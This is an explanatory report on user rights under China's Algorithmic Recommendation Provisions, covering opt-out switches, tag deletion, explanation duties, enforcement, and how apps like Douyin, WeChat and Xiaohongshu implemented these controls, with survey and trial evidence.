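# User rights under China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions: switching off personalization, deleting tags and getting explanations

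## What do the Provisions entitle users to, and what do they leave out?

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are Chinese regulations for apps and websites that use algorithms to decide what people see. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and coordinates enforcement, issued them jointly with the State Administration for Market Regulation and two ministries, one responsible for the police and the other for industry and information technology. The official text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is dated 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022. Much of it concerns content control and state supervision, but one chapter covers users. It lets them refuse personalized recommendation (the choosing or ranking of content, goods or advertisements from data about the user), delete labels that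 platforms have attached to them, and learn in outline how the algorithm works.

Article 2 applies the Provisions to any internet information service in mainland China that uses algorithms to generate content, personalize recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches or dispatch work (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). This includes short-video apps, shopping sites, search engines and food-delivery services.

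To personalize recommendations, companies collect users' browsing and purchase records and build profiles from them, as the legal scholar 丁 describes in *用户画像、个性化推荐与个人信息保护*. According to Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, a profile also includes location and time of use, and changes with every click. Part of it may consist of user tags, which are labels for an interest or trait, such as "camping" or "new parent". The system then scores each item by how likely the user is to watch, click or buy, and puts the highest scores first. In an invented and much simplified example, Li watches camping videos to the end and skips football. The app has three videos to rank, with general popularity scores of 0.6 for a football clip, 0.5 for a news report and 0.3 for a tent review. Li's "camping" tag adds 0.5 to the tent review, and the record of skipping takes 0.2 off the football clip. Li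 sees the tent review first (0.8), then the news (0.5), then football (0.4). If the app ignores everything it knows about Li, football comes first, followed by the news and the tent review. If Li deletes only the tag, the news comes first, because the record of skipping still lowers football's score.

### Articles 16 and 17, clause by clause

Article 16 requires platforms to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish the "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms" of the service in a suitable manner. Both duties concern the service as a whole. Li can learn that the app ranks videos by predicted interest, but Article 16 does not require anyone to tell Li why the tent review came first. The draft that the CAC released for comment in August 2021 required slightly more. As translated by Stanford's DigiChina project in *Internet Information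 Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), it does not include the word "main", and it requires platforms to make their ranking rules more transparent and understandable. The final Article 12 only encourages them to do so. Services that can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the CAC, which publishes part of each filing.

The first paragraph of Article 17 gives users an off switch for personalized recommendation. A platform must offer users an option that does not target their individual characteristics, or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. When a user switches it off, the platform must "immediately cease providing related services".

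The "or" lets the platform choose between these two designs. A platform that chooses the first can keep its recommender running and withhold Li's data from it, so that Li gets football, news and tent in that order, still scored and sorted by machine. The second, read literally, would go much further, since Article 2 also counts ranking and search filtering as algorithmic recommendation. A platform has little apparent reason to give those up when the first design also complies. In both the Chinese and the English, the word "convenient" and the duty to stop immediately apply only to the second design. A regulator could well expect the first design to be convenient and take effect immediately too, but the text does not require this.

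Article 17 also does not specify where in an app the option must appear, how long a refusal lasts, or whether personalization may be on by default. The companies that built off switches in 2022 had to decide those points themselves. The article governs how a platform uses behavioral data when it makes recommendations, but does not require the platform to stop collecting that data once a user has opted out.

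The second paragraph of Article 17 requires platforms to provide functions for choosing or deleting tags. It contains no express right to view tags, but some right to view them follows because users cannot delete tags they cannot see. How much of the list a platform must show remains open. The Chinese text limits the duty to tags that target the user's personal characteristics, while the English translation applies that phrase to the recommendation service. Under the Chinese text, a platform could therefore argue that an internal label, such as the number of a cluster of viewers with similar habits, is not a tag about a personal characteristic.

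The August 2021 draft had no such qualifier, and it let users "choose, revise, or delete" their tags. CGTN's *Chinese regulator moves to allow internet users to switch off algorithms* said users should be able to select or modify tags. The final version dropped "revise." If the app takes Li for a new parent because Li once bought a pram for a friend, Li can delete the tag but cannot demand under Article 17 that the platform correct it. The final version also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from Article 10, as Toner and colleagues point out. The article still bans using unlawful or harmful keywords as tags.

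The third paragraph of Article 17 requires a platform to give an explanation and bear liability "according to the law" when its algorithm has "a major influence on users' rights and interests". The draft had allowed anyone who believed an algorithm had affected them in this way to demand an explanation and an improvement or remedy. The final version instead makes the explanation a duty of the platform, omits the remedy and refers to other law.

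That other law is chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data protection statute, in force since 1 November 2021. Under Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), a person may demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and may refuse a decision that a company makes by automated means alone. Neither the PIPL nor the Provisions define "major influence". In *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善*, 牛 and 陈 (2024) read it as covering only substantive negative effects on a person's rights and duties. On that reading, an automated loan refusal might qualify, but the position of a tent review in Li's feed almost certainly would not. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, 刘 and 赵 (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, find the clause too vague for judges to apply consistently. They propose that a court first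 decide whether the influence was major, then whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how much detail the setting called for, and what liability follows.

### What older laws already required

The opt-out was not new within China, although the headline of *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the Provisions a world first. The PIPL had required an opt-out four months earlier for information and marketing that companies push to people by automated decision-making. Like the Provisions, it gives companies a choice, in this case between offering an option that does not target personal characteristics and offering a convenient way to refuse. Article 18 of the *E-Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China*, in force since 2019, contains an older and narrower version. It requires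 a shop that tailors search results to a consumer's hobbies or buying habits to also provide options that do not target that person's traits. The E-Commerce Law excludes news, audio and video programs and other online content services, so it would not cover Li's video feed.

| | E-Commerce Law, Art. 18 | PIPL, Art. 24 | Provisions, Arts. 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Search results for goods and services | Automated decisions that use personal information | Algorithmic recommendation services |
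| Opt-out | Option not based on personal traits | Such an option, or a convenient way to refuse | Such an option, or a convenient off switch |
| Tags | No rule | No rule | Choose or delete |
| Explanation | No rule | On request, if the decision has a major influence | Platform's duty, if the algorithm has a major influence |
| Publishing how the algorithm works | No rule | General duty of transparency | Basic principles, purposes, main mechanisms |
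| Highest fine on a company | 500,000 yuan | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | 100,000 yuan |

The Provisions therefore add tag controls, a duty to publish how the recommender works, and a duty to stop recommendations immediately when a user switches them off. They also extend the opt-out to recommendation services in general, whatever a company calls its processing of personal data.

Unlike the Provisions, the PIPL lets people obtain a copy of their personal information and have errors in it corrected, under Articles 45 and 46. These rights are close to what the drafters removed from the Provisions' tag clause. Li could try applying them to the mistaken "new parent" label, which appears to count as personal information because Article 4 of the PIPL defines the term as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. But Li would have to make a data request instead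 of tapping a button that Article 17 of the Provisions guarantees.

### What stays on after the switch

When a user opts out of personalization, the app still uses a system to select and rank what appears in the non-personalized feed. Under Article 2, that system remains subject to the Provisions.

Two of the duties that continue to apply after a user opts out concern content. Article 6 requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", official phrases for content in line with the values that the Communist Party promotes. Under Article 11, such content must appear on front pages, hot-search lists, selected topics, rankings and pop-up windows. Platforms must also set up manual intervention alongside user choice. The Provisions don't explicitly say that these duties still apply after a user opts out, but neither article makes an exception, and it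 is difficult to read the articles together in any other way.

Suppose Li's app meets the duty by adding 0.4 to the news report. The report now scores 0.9 and comes first whether personalization is on or off, ahead of the tent review at 0.8 when it is on and the football clip at 0.6 when it is off. Turning personalization off therefore only changes the order of the tent review and the football clip. Similarly, a platform can satisfy the first design in Article 17 while showing Li any number of advertisements, as long as they are untargeted.

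### Complaints, fines and courts

A user who cannot find the switch, or finds that it does not work, can first complain to the platform. Article 22 requires the platform to provide an accessible complaint channel and state the procedure and time limit for a reply. Article 30 lets anyone report a violation to the CAC or another responsible department, which must handle the report promptly.

Under Article 31, a platform that breaches Articles 16, 17 or 22 first receives a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but higher than in the draft. The DigiChina translation of the draft shows a range of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, which did not apply to the rules on switching off personalization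 or giving explanations.

Under Article 31, however, if a law or administrative regulation already provides a penalty, that penalty applies instead. A company that processes personal information in breach of the PIPL faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the violation, and in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. For shopping searches, Article 77 of the E-Commerce Law sets fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, along with confiscation of illegal income. Violating the off-switch requirement, which mostly repeats older law, could therefore bring heavy penalties, while violating the requirements for tag controls and published principles, which the Provisions introduced, may bring only the smaller penalties in Article 31. A serious failure to delete tags might still count as a PIPL violation if a regulator treated the tags as personal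 information.

The gap for online shops looks likely to persist. *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Ministry of Commerce, 2026), a draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law, leaves Articles 18 and 77 unchanged. It proposes fines of up to 5 percent of turnover for the worst offenses. These would apply to breaches of four named articles "and other provisions", and Article 18 is not among the four.

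Users can also sue, but they have to rely on the PIPL to do so. Its Article 50 lets people sue a company that has refused their request. Under Article 69, a company that has caused damage must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault, and Article 70 allows prosecutors and consumer organizations to sue when a violation harms many people. Winning may be hard, however. In the related area of algorithmic price discrimination, which the same Article 24 of the PIPL prohibits, successful consumer cases are extremely rare, according to *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (温 and 朱, 2025).

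No known judgment deals with a platform's refusal to let a user switch off personalization or to give an explanation, though one may exist. The nearest case is a dispute before the Jinshan court in Shanghai, which the local newspaper Xinmin Evening News covered in *平台推个性化广告侵犯隐私* (2022). A law student had turned off personalized advertising on a well-known social platform, but the setting expired after six months and the advertising resumed automatically. She sued to stop the automatic restart and claimed 10,000 yuan in losses. The court's view was that the platform could lawfully sell advertising, but needed express consent to collect and analyze user data for it and could not make a user's refusal expire. The two sides settled through court mediation, and the platform agreed to remove the automatic restart and compensate her. The court's view therefore never became a judgment, and the settlement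 bound only that platform.

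## How did apps build the off switch, and did people find and use it?

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, let users refuse personalized advertising before the Provisions existed, but the option was hard to reach and temporary. In December 2020 the Shanghai Consumer Council, a local watchdog, published a study of advertising in 600 randomly selected apps. Dou (2020) reports in *WeChat, Autohome, Other Apps Are Forcing Too Many Ads on Surfers* that 58 percent of the apps carried advertisements, and that users could not close almost 70 percent of these with a simple click. The council was especially critical of WeChat. The South China Morning Post reported in *WeChat advertising practices called out by watchdog group* (2020) that to switch off personalized advertising, a user had to scroll to the bottom of the app's privacy policy, follow a link to a web page, log in again and find the toggle.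 Personalization came back on automatically after six months. The council recommended that users be able to switch it off permanently.

By 2021 Tencent had cut the opt-out route from 11 steps to five. Both counts come from the council, so they are comparable. The council acknowledged the improvement but asked whether Tencent stopped collecting data about users who opted out or only stopped using it for advertising. If Tencent was still collecting the data, the council wanted to know the legal basis, according to SCMP's *Consumer group questions Tencent over data privacy policy for WeChat personalised ads* (2021). Users can't tell which it is, because they would see untargeted ads either way. WeChat acknowledged that opting out would not reduce the number of ads they see.

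Tencent was changing other privacy settings around the same time. The agency blog ikkyinchina describes three WeChat updates from October onward and attributes some of the new features to the PIPL.

### The rollout of March 2022

By 15 March 2022, two weeks after the Provisions took effect, eight well-known apps had an off switch: Douyin (short video), Toutiao (news), Taobao (shopping), WeChat, Baidu (search), Weibo (microblogging), Xiaohongshu (lifestyle) and Dianping (restaurant reviews). The list comes from Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close "Personalize Recommendations"* (2022). TechNode also reported the rollout, but both outlets relied on the same article in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, so their reports aren't independent.

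According to Pandaily, users could switch off personalization "with one click", but most apps buried the option deep in their settings, so the click came after a series of menus. Reaching it on Douyin took at least four steps, according to Wei and Yan's *Measuring Users' Awareness of Content Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). China Daily's *regulation on algorithms must have teeth* (2022) accused most companies of hiding the button because they did not want users to have it. Little seems to have changed four months later, when Ji Yu wrote in *早该如此* (2022), a column in Xinmin Evening News, that users still had to hunt for the switch among privacy and advertising settings.

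The records for Douyin, Taobao and WeChat are incomplete. The Taobao entry below comes from Xiong Jie, an IT professional whose commentary CSIS translated.

| | Douyin | Taobao | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can switch off | Personalized content and personalized advertisements, separately | Personalized recommendations, presumably of goods | Personalized advertisements; by March 2022 also "personalized recommendations", scope unclear |
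| Route | At least four steps | In the settings; number of steps unknown | Privacy policy and web login in 2020 (11 steps); five steps in 2021 |
| Expiry | No time limit known | No time limit known | Six months in 2020; unclear after that |
| Source | Wei and Yan, 2023 | CSIS, March 2022 | SCMP, 2020; SCMP, 2021; Pandaily, 2022 |

The Jinshan court case shows that expiry dates remained after the Provisions took effect. Xinmin Evening News did not name the social platform involved. The platform's six-month limit matches WeChat's in 2020, but Ji suspected that other companies did the same, so the match is weak evidence that the platform was WeChat. After the settlement, the court sent the operator a formal recommendation to follow the law on personal information more closely. The operator replied that it recognized the practice was illegal and had changed the setting, apparently for all its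 users, not only the student who sued.

### Xiong Jie's test

Xiong published the commentary on 2 March 2022, when several major apps already had off switches. Xiong, an IT professional who knew what to look for, still needed a fair amount of time to find them. Xiong thought the companies wanted this, since a function that most users cannot find might as well not exist.

Xiong then switched off personalization on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. By a rough count, Zhihu's "Select" page showed at most three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept coming back, and several times the first page contained the same item twice. Nothing from Zhihu's "Hot List", its most visited content, appeared on the page.

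Xiong suspected that Zhihu had deliberately thinned out the feed to make users turn personalization back on. The best evidence for this is the missing Hot List, which Zhihu could still have shown because a list of what is popular with everyone requires no data about Xiong. But the thin feed might also have resulted from neglect, if Zhihu had designed the page around personalization and then rushed to add the switch before a deadline.

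One person's test can show that something happened, but not how often. Other Zhihu users may have had fuller feeds, and Zhihu may have improved the page later. Xiong also gave no count for the page before switching off personalization, so the size of the drop is unknown. The test is better evidence of how hard the switches were to find. If a professional deliberately looking for them has trouble, a casual user will probably do worse, and many users will not know there is anything to look for.

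### Should apps have to ask first?

Xiong proposed that regulators consider requiring apps to get users' express permission before personalizing anything, on the model of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Li, the camping enthusiast from the earlier example, would then see the football clip first until Li agreed to personalization. A company that wanted to personalize would have a reason to make the choice easy to find, whereas under the Provisions it has a reason to make it hard to find.

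The Jinshan court took a similar view of advertising, but Article 17 does not require prior consent.

There is a reasonable case for leaving personalization on by default. In *算法悖论与制度因应* (2022), the legal scholar Xu Ke and the economist Cheng Hua argue that when companies have to ask first, people agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. They were writing about personalized prices, but the point applies just as well to feeds. Many people also like personalization. In Xu and Cheng's survey, 40 percent said that recommendation algorithms helped them find plentiful information and saved them time, and only 7.17 percent wanted companies to show everyone the same advertisements. *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023), which followed 53 users for three days, found that switching personalization off can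 be unpleasant.

None of this fully rebuts Xiong. If most people value personalization, most will presumably agree to it when asked, and companies will lose little by asking. The argument about uninformed consent also applies to the present system, because a user who has never found the switch has not made an informed choice to leave personalization on. Much would depend on how the request was designed. A screen with two equally prominent buttons would show more about what people want than a box they have to tick before they can use the app.

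Platforms can also offer more than an on/off switch. Wang and colleagues recommend that they offer several levels of personalization. In May 2025, Douyin added a feature for evaluating content preferences (Dou 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*).

### Who says they switch off?

Xu and Cheng ran their survey in December 2021, a month after the PIPL took effect and before the Provisions did. They sent 15 million questionnaires through the payment app Alipay and the survey site Wenjuanxing and received 6,941 valid responses, about one for every 2,160 sent. Two thirds of the respondents were men. Xu and Cheng argue that the low response rate need not bias the results because they wanted to hear from people with real experience of algorithms. But people who choose to answer 27 questions about algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than most.

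About 79 percent of respondents thought companies' use of algorithms risked harming users' rights and interests, and 60 percent thought personalized recommendations violated their privacy. But when Xu and Cheng asked how people felt about companies recommending goods based on tags such as sex, interests, location and browsing history, only 28.99 percent wanted to switch this off.

Xu and Cheng call the mismatch between people's worries and their behavior an "algorithm paradox", after the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give their data away. They offer several explanations. Companies may steer people through default settings and obscure language, or people may know the risks and decide that the convenience is worth it. Moving the off switch to the home screen would get many more people to use it if bad menus are the main obstacle, but would change little if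 people have already decided that the convenience outweighs the risks.

Xu and Cheng's survey does not measure how many people used the off switch, because it relied on what respondents said they did. It asked, "To avoid the possible adverse effects of algorithms, what do you usually do?" More than 45 percent chose switching off personalized recommendation, well above the share who wanted to switch off recommendations of goods based on tags. The two questions differ, and someone might switch off news recommendations but keep shopping ones. Still, it is odd that so many more people reported switching off recommendations than wanted to, especially when many switches were hard to find. The 45 percent figure may partly reflect what respondents thought they ought to do.

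Respondents with more education were more likely to say they had switched off personalization. Of those with a high-school education or less, 16 percent had taken none of the protective steps on Xu and Cheng's list. Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, found a similar pattern in an online convenience sample of 951 people aged 18 to 45. More educated people and frequent social media users were more aware of algorithms, and people who were more aware did more to counteract algorithmic filtering. However, people can counteract filtering without using the off switch, for example by searching for topics the app does not suggest.

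Wei and Yan asked about the switch more directly, surveying residents of a rural town in Guangxi, in southern China, after Douyin had introduced its switches. They spread the questionnaire from person to person through WeChat and the messaging app QQ and got 377 valid responses, 309 from people who had used Douyin. Students and people under 25 were overrepresented.

About half of the Douyin users thought they knew how to switch off personalized content. Wei and Yan explained the steps to those who did not know about the option, and asked people about their choices. A third chose to switch off personalized content, and two thirds chose to switch off personalized advertisements. Wei and Yan describe this part of the study as a question about willingness and did not check anyone's settings, so the figures measure what people say they want once they have heard of the switch, not how many had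 used it.

Respondents seem to have overstated even their knowledge of where the switch was. When Wei and Yan interviewed six of them, one who had claimed to know how to switch off content recommendations guessed that such buttons were normally in the settings, "but I haven't gone through them." Others complained that Douyin hid the button too deeply, or that using it was too much trouble.

The gap between content and advertising suggests that many people do not object to personalization itself. Several respondents wanted personalized advertisements off so that they would buy less. People who better understood that Douyin tailored videos to them were more likely to keep personalized content, while those more aware of privacy and ethical problems were more likely to switch it off. Teaching people how recommendation works might therefore increase or reduce use of the switch, depending on what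 the lesson emphasizes.

Other surveys are less relevant to the switch than they may seem. In a Peking University report cited by Pandaily, half of the respondents said they wanted to escape from the network and their smartphones because of algorithms, but someone who wants that might have no interest in a different Douyin feed.

No platform or regulator is known to have published the share of users who have switched personalization off. The companies could presumably calculate it easily, since their systems must record which accounts to exclude. A useful figure would give the share of active users who have personalization off on a given day, separately for content and advertising. Counting everyone who has ever switched it off would give too high a figure, because some users turn it back on.

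### The Peking University trial

Researchers at Peking University have designed a trial that checks people's settings. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) registered it in May 2025 as *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*. In January they had registered a pilot, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function* (2025), with a plan for 600 users, which they later doubled to 1,200, the same number as in the May registration. Two of them were also on the team for an earlier experiment, planned for December 2024 and described in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* by Gao, Gao and colleagues. It asked Douyin users only whether they were willing to switch off personalization, unwilling or uncertain.

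The plan randomly divides the 1,200 Douyin users into three groups of 400. One group first reads that switching off personalization can help curb overuse, and a week later that it can broaden the range of information they see. Another group reads the same messages in the opposite order. The control group reads unrelated texts of similar length. Everyone answers a further survey one week after the second message, and another four weeks after that.

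During the first week, each treated group has seen only one message, so the researchers can compare the two messages with each other and with the unrelated text. After the second week, both groups have seen both messages, so any difference between the groups reflects the order of the messages.

Participants upload screenshots of the Douyin page that contains the off switch, so the researchers do not have to rely on self-reports. The researchers also measure how long people use Douyin. They expect some participants to turn personalization back on, so they ask about reasons for doing so.

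To take the screenshots, however, every participant, including those in the control group, has to open the page with the switch. The trial therefore removes the obstacle that Xiong and Wei and Yan's interviewees complained about. It can show whether people use the switch once they have found it and whether a short message changes their minds, but not how many would find it unaided. Even the control group may switch off personalization more often than ordinary users do.

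In the registration, the researchers assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for the outcome "switched off or not". For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who switch off, and its maximum is 0.5, when p is one half. Researchers often assume the maximum when they do not know p, because it gives the most cautious estimate of how many participants they need. The 0.5 does not mean that half of Douyin's users have switched personalization off.

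With 400 people in each group, the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect is about

2.8 × 0.5 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.099,

or 9.9 percentage points. If the true share were close to 5 percent, the standard deviation would be only about 0.22, and the trial could detect a difference of roughly 4 points. A message that persuaded one user in a hundred would still escape notice, although on an app with hundreds of millions of users that would be a lot of people.

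The researchers planned to finish on 6 July 2025. They have not posted results in either registration.

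## What can users see and change of their tags, and what do platforms explain?

A user whose feed is wrong in only one respect does not need to switch off personalization. If an app has wrongly tagged Li as a new parent, Li should only have to delete that tag. But Li has to see the tag first, and deleting it achieves little if the app adds it again the next time Li lingers on a picture of a pram.

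The closest thing to a tag list on Xiaohongshu is "Choose your interests", which Li, Kuo and colleagues describe in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). Users pick topics and can edit their choices later. In May 2025, Douyin added a feature that lets users review what they recently browsed and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu launched a similar one, according to Dou.

These features show topics that users chose or things they have looked at, which may differ from what the app has concluded about them. Li never chose "new parent", so that tag would not be on a list of chosen interests. A list of recent videos might show the pram that led to the mistake, but not the tag.

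Diantao, Alibaba's livestream shopping app, lets users object to individual recommendations. According to its notice, *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, they can long-press a livestream and choose to see no more of that host or that kind of stream. A separate page in the privacy settings covers personalized recommendation in general.

No known published study has tested whether deleting a tag changes the feed. The likely effect depends on how the recommender works.

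### Tags with names and numbers without them

In the commentary that CSIS translated, Xiong Jie contrasts linear regression with deep learning. Linear regression, the simplest kind of model, gives each known fact about a user a weight, so an auditor can see which facts mattered. Engineers can also derive new labels from those facts, such as "considerable buying power" from someone's phone model and shopping list. A deep-learning model passes the data through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate numbers have almost no real-world meaning. Labels like "considerable buying power" are easy to display and delete, but it is much less clear what a delete button would do to those intermediate numbers.

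Douyin mainly uses deep learning. Its algorithm "barely relies on manual tags", according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). Douyin finds candidate videos with a "two-tower" model. One network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. The app then looks for videos whose numbers match the user's.

A common way to measure the match is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results. Suppose Li's list is (0.8, −0.3), the tent review's is (0.7, 0.1) and the football clip's is (−0.2, 0.9). Real lists are far longer. The tent review scores 0.8 × 0.7 + (−0.3) × 0.1 = 0.53, and the football clip scores 0.8 × (−0.2) + (−0.3) × 0.9 = −0.43. Li's numbers capture an interest in camping, but neither is labeled "camping". If the app also displays a "camping" tag and Li deletes it, the 0.8 doesn't change unless the company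 has connected the delete button to the model.

A company could do that by removing camping videos from the history it feeds into the model. It could also filter camping videos out of the results, which is probably easier, but then the model would still contain what it had learned about Li.

The interest can also return. Douyin says its recommendations adjust within minutes of new behavior, so watching one more tent review to the end might be enough to bring it back. Article 17 does not forbid this. That is reasonable for some tags, since a person who tires of camping videos in November may want them again in May, but someone who deletes a tag because it is wrong or embarrassing would presumably want it to stay deleted.

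In a legal commentary from early 2022, also translated by CSIS, lawyers argued that tags differ from personal information, and that it would only become clear in practice how the PIPL's right to deletion could support deleting them. This distinction would weaken Li's case for using the PIPL to correct the "new parent" tag.

### Tags that platforms may not use

Article 10 bars platforms from recording unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests or using them as tags to recommend content. For example, an app may not tag someone as a fan of pornography and recommend more of it, even if the tag is accurate.

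The legal commentary supports the rule with findings from a research center at Nandu, a Chinese newspaper group. The center tested the audio app Dragonfly FM and found links to adult content, dating services and vulgar videos on the home page of its youth mode. The commentary also says that some social apps reportedly sent private pictures of minors and near-pornographic videos to people searching for parenting topics. It suggests that the apps may have tagged these users with keywords related to child pornography.

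That last step is a guess. The Dragonfly FM test showed what was on the page, but an advertiser could have bought the same space for every user, with no tag involved. A deep-learning model could also have produced the other recommendations without any keyword, by learning which items the same people tend to open. Article 10's ban on keywords would then not address the cause. Article 18, which forbids platforms to push harmful content to minors, applies however the content was selected, so it looks more useful for a youth mode.

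### What the filings disclose

In August 2022 the CAC published its first batch of algorithm filings, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*. The list has 30 entries, 17 of them for personalized recommendation. The others cover search, rankings, delivery and the generation of text or video. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the app, a filing number and a sentence or so on what the algorithm does.

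Douyin's entry, which also covers Toutiao and the video app Xigua, says the algorithm recommends content, goods and services based on users' clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. Taobao's entry mentions visits and past searches. Only one of the 30 entries, the one for NetEase News, mentions tags. The app uses them, along with past clicks, to choose which stories to send as notifications. Unusually, the entry for top stories on Tencent News discloses that the company ranks them using "intervention strategies".

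The entries leave out the weight of each signal, how long a company keeps the data, and how to switch off personalization. They also include no code, and it was unclear how much companies had shown regulators in private, according to Business Standard's *In a First Top Internet Companies Share Key Algorithms with Govt* (2022). Users learn from the list that Douyin tracks what they watch, which most could have guessed.

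Diantao's notice is more detailed, and its layout follows Article 16, with separate rows for principles, mechanisms and purposes. The principles row says the app collects browsing and search records, device information and service logs, and uses them to predict the preferences of groups of people. The mechanisms row says the app matches livestreams to those preferences, ranks them, adjusts to new browsing in real time and mixes in some variety. Both rows seem adequate for a duty to publish the basics.

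The row on purposes is weaker. It gives the purpose as showing users livestreams and videos, which describes what the app does but not why. Article 16 requires platforms to disclose "purposes and motives", but Diantao's commercial motive appears only under principles, where the notice mentions advertising to these groups in Diantao and in other companies' apps. A regulator who read "motives" strictly could ask for a fuller explanation.

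The notice is the same for everyone, so it doesn't explain individual recommendations, and Article 16 doesn't require it to. The reference to groups might help Alibaba argue that the duty to let users delete tags doesn't cover its labels.

### The campaign and Douyin's website

In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign against algorithm problems on large platforms. Its leaders included the Communist Party's cyberspace affairs commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). One target was the information cocoon, the narrowing of what people see to what already interests them. Regulators pressed companies to change how their algorithms recommended content and improve the related controls.

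Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January 2025. That month, its vice president, Li Liang, denied that its algorithm contributed to filter bubbles. In late March, the company opened a website called the Safety and Trust Center, which explains how it recommends and moderates videos.

According to the site, Douyin ranks videos by predicting how likely a user is to take an action, such as finishing or sharing a video, and multiplying that probability by a weight for the action's value. Early on, Douyin mostly tried to maximize the share of users who finished a video, but it now balances many objectives, including long-term satisfaction and variety.

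The weights matter a lot. In the invented example below, the app adds up the scores for two actions, and finishing a video has a weight of 1.

| | Chance that Li finishes it | Chance that Li shares it | Score if sharing has a weight of 4 | Score if sharing has a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent review | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Football clip | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The app's predictions about Li are the same in both cases, but the tent review comes first with one weight and the football clip with the other. Even if Li understood the formula, Li would also need the weights and the predictions to know why a video came first.

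The site says moderation combines machine and human review, with up to three rounds. As a video gets more traffic, Douyin reviews it more often and applies a stricter standard, according to a summary on ganhuoku.cn. A video that does well with viewers can therefore still disappear from feeds for reasons unrelated to their interests.

According to Feng in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, the site also denies that Douyin spies on its users. The site acknowledges that people may feel watched when they search for pet food in one app and then see ads for it in another.

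In March 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration. Visitors can watch the two-tower model match videos to virtual users, and move a slider that adds random variation to the recommendations. This teaches them how such a system works, but doesn't show them what Douyin has inferred about them. The site had received more than 2 million visits in just under a year, according to Huanqiu's *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* (2026), an article that reads like a company announcement. Douyin has more than 600 million daily users, so even if nobody visited twice, at most about one in 300 has seen the site.

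### After the campaign

The CAC reported on the new controls in May 2025. Besides its preference tool, Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button for people who wanted to get away from their usual content. The CAC said that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also improved user choice, variety and transparency. But a CAC official admitted that problems remained, including poorly working features and low-quality recommendations, and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. The official promised regular inspections.

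The CAC admitted this even though it had good reason to present its campaign as a success. The admission also suggests that it checked whether the controls worked, not only whether they existed.

A later industry standard, the Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), has been in force since 24 December 2025. It calls on platforms that recommend by interest tags to let users choose their tags and mark individual items as "not interested". It does not mention deleting tags, which Article 17 requires platforms to allow. The standard goes further than the Provisions by recommending that users be able to increase or reduce recommendations of each type of content. Kuaishou and Alibaba helped to draft it, but ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaohongshu are not among the listed drafters.

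Under the standard, platforms should also publish their explanations in a prominent place, but an app's settings page counts as one, so a company could comply by putting the explanation in the same menus where users struggled to find the off switch. Platforms should update the explanation within two working days of completing the regulatory formalities for a major change. The standard has no provision for explaining to individual users why they were shown a particular video, but it does provide for individual explanations about coupons. If users cannot claim or use a coupon, the platform should tell them the real reason, unless this would reveal trade secrets.

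The controls can also fail. From the evening of 31 August 2026 into the next day, a fault on Douyin filled many users' feeds with content unrelated to their interests. Marking it "not interested" or swiping past it did not help, as Yicai reported in *算法机制错乱 抖音突发大面积服务异常* (2026). Users noticed because the change was sudden and widespread, but a "not interested" button that had never worked properly would be harder to detect.

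### Do users manage to steer their feeds?

Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Xiaohongshu, Douyin and similar apps between December 2022 and April 2023, when the off switches existed but the 2025 controls did not. Most participants were between 18 and 25. Twenty-one had used the "not interested" button, more than any other control. Only three had chosen topics of interest, and participants either had not noticed that they could edit these later or saw no need to.

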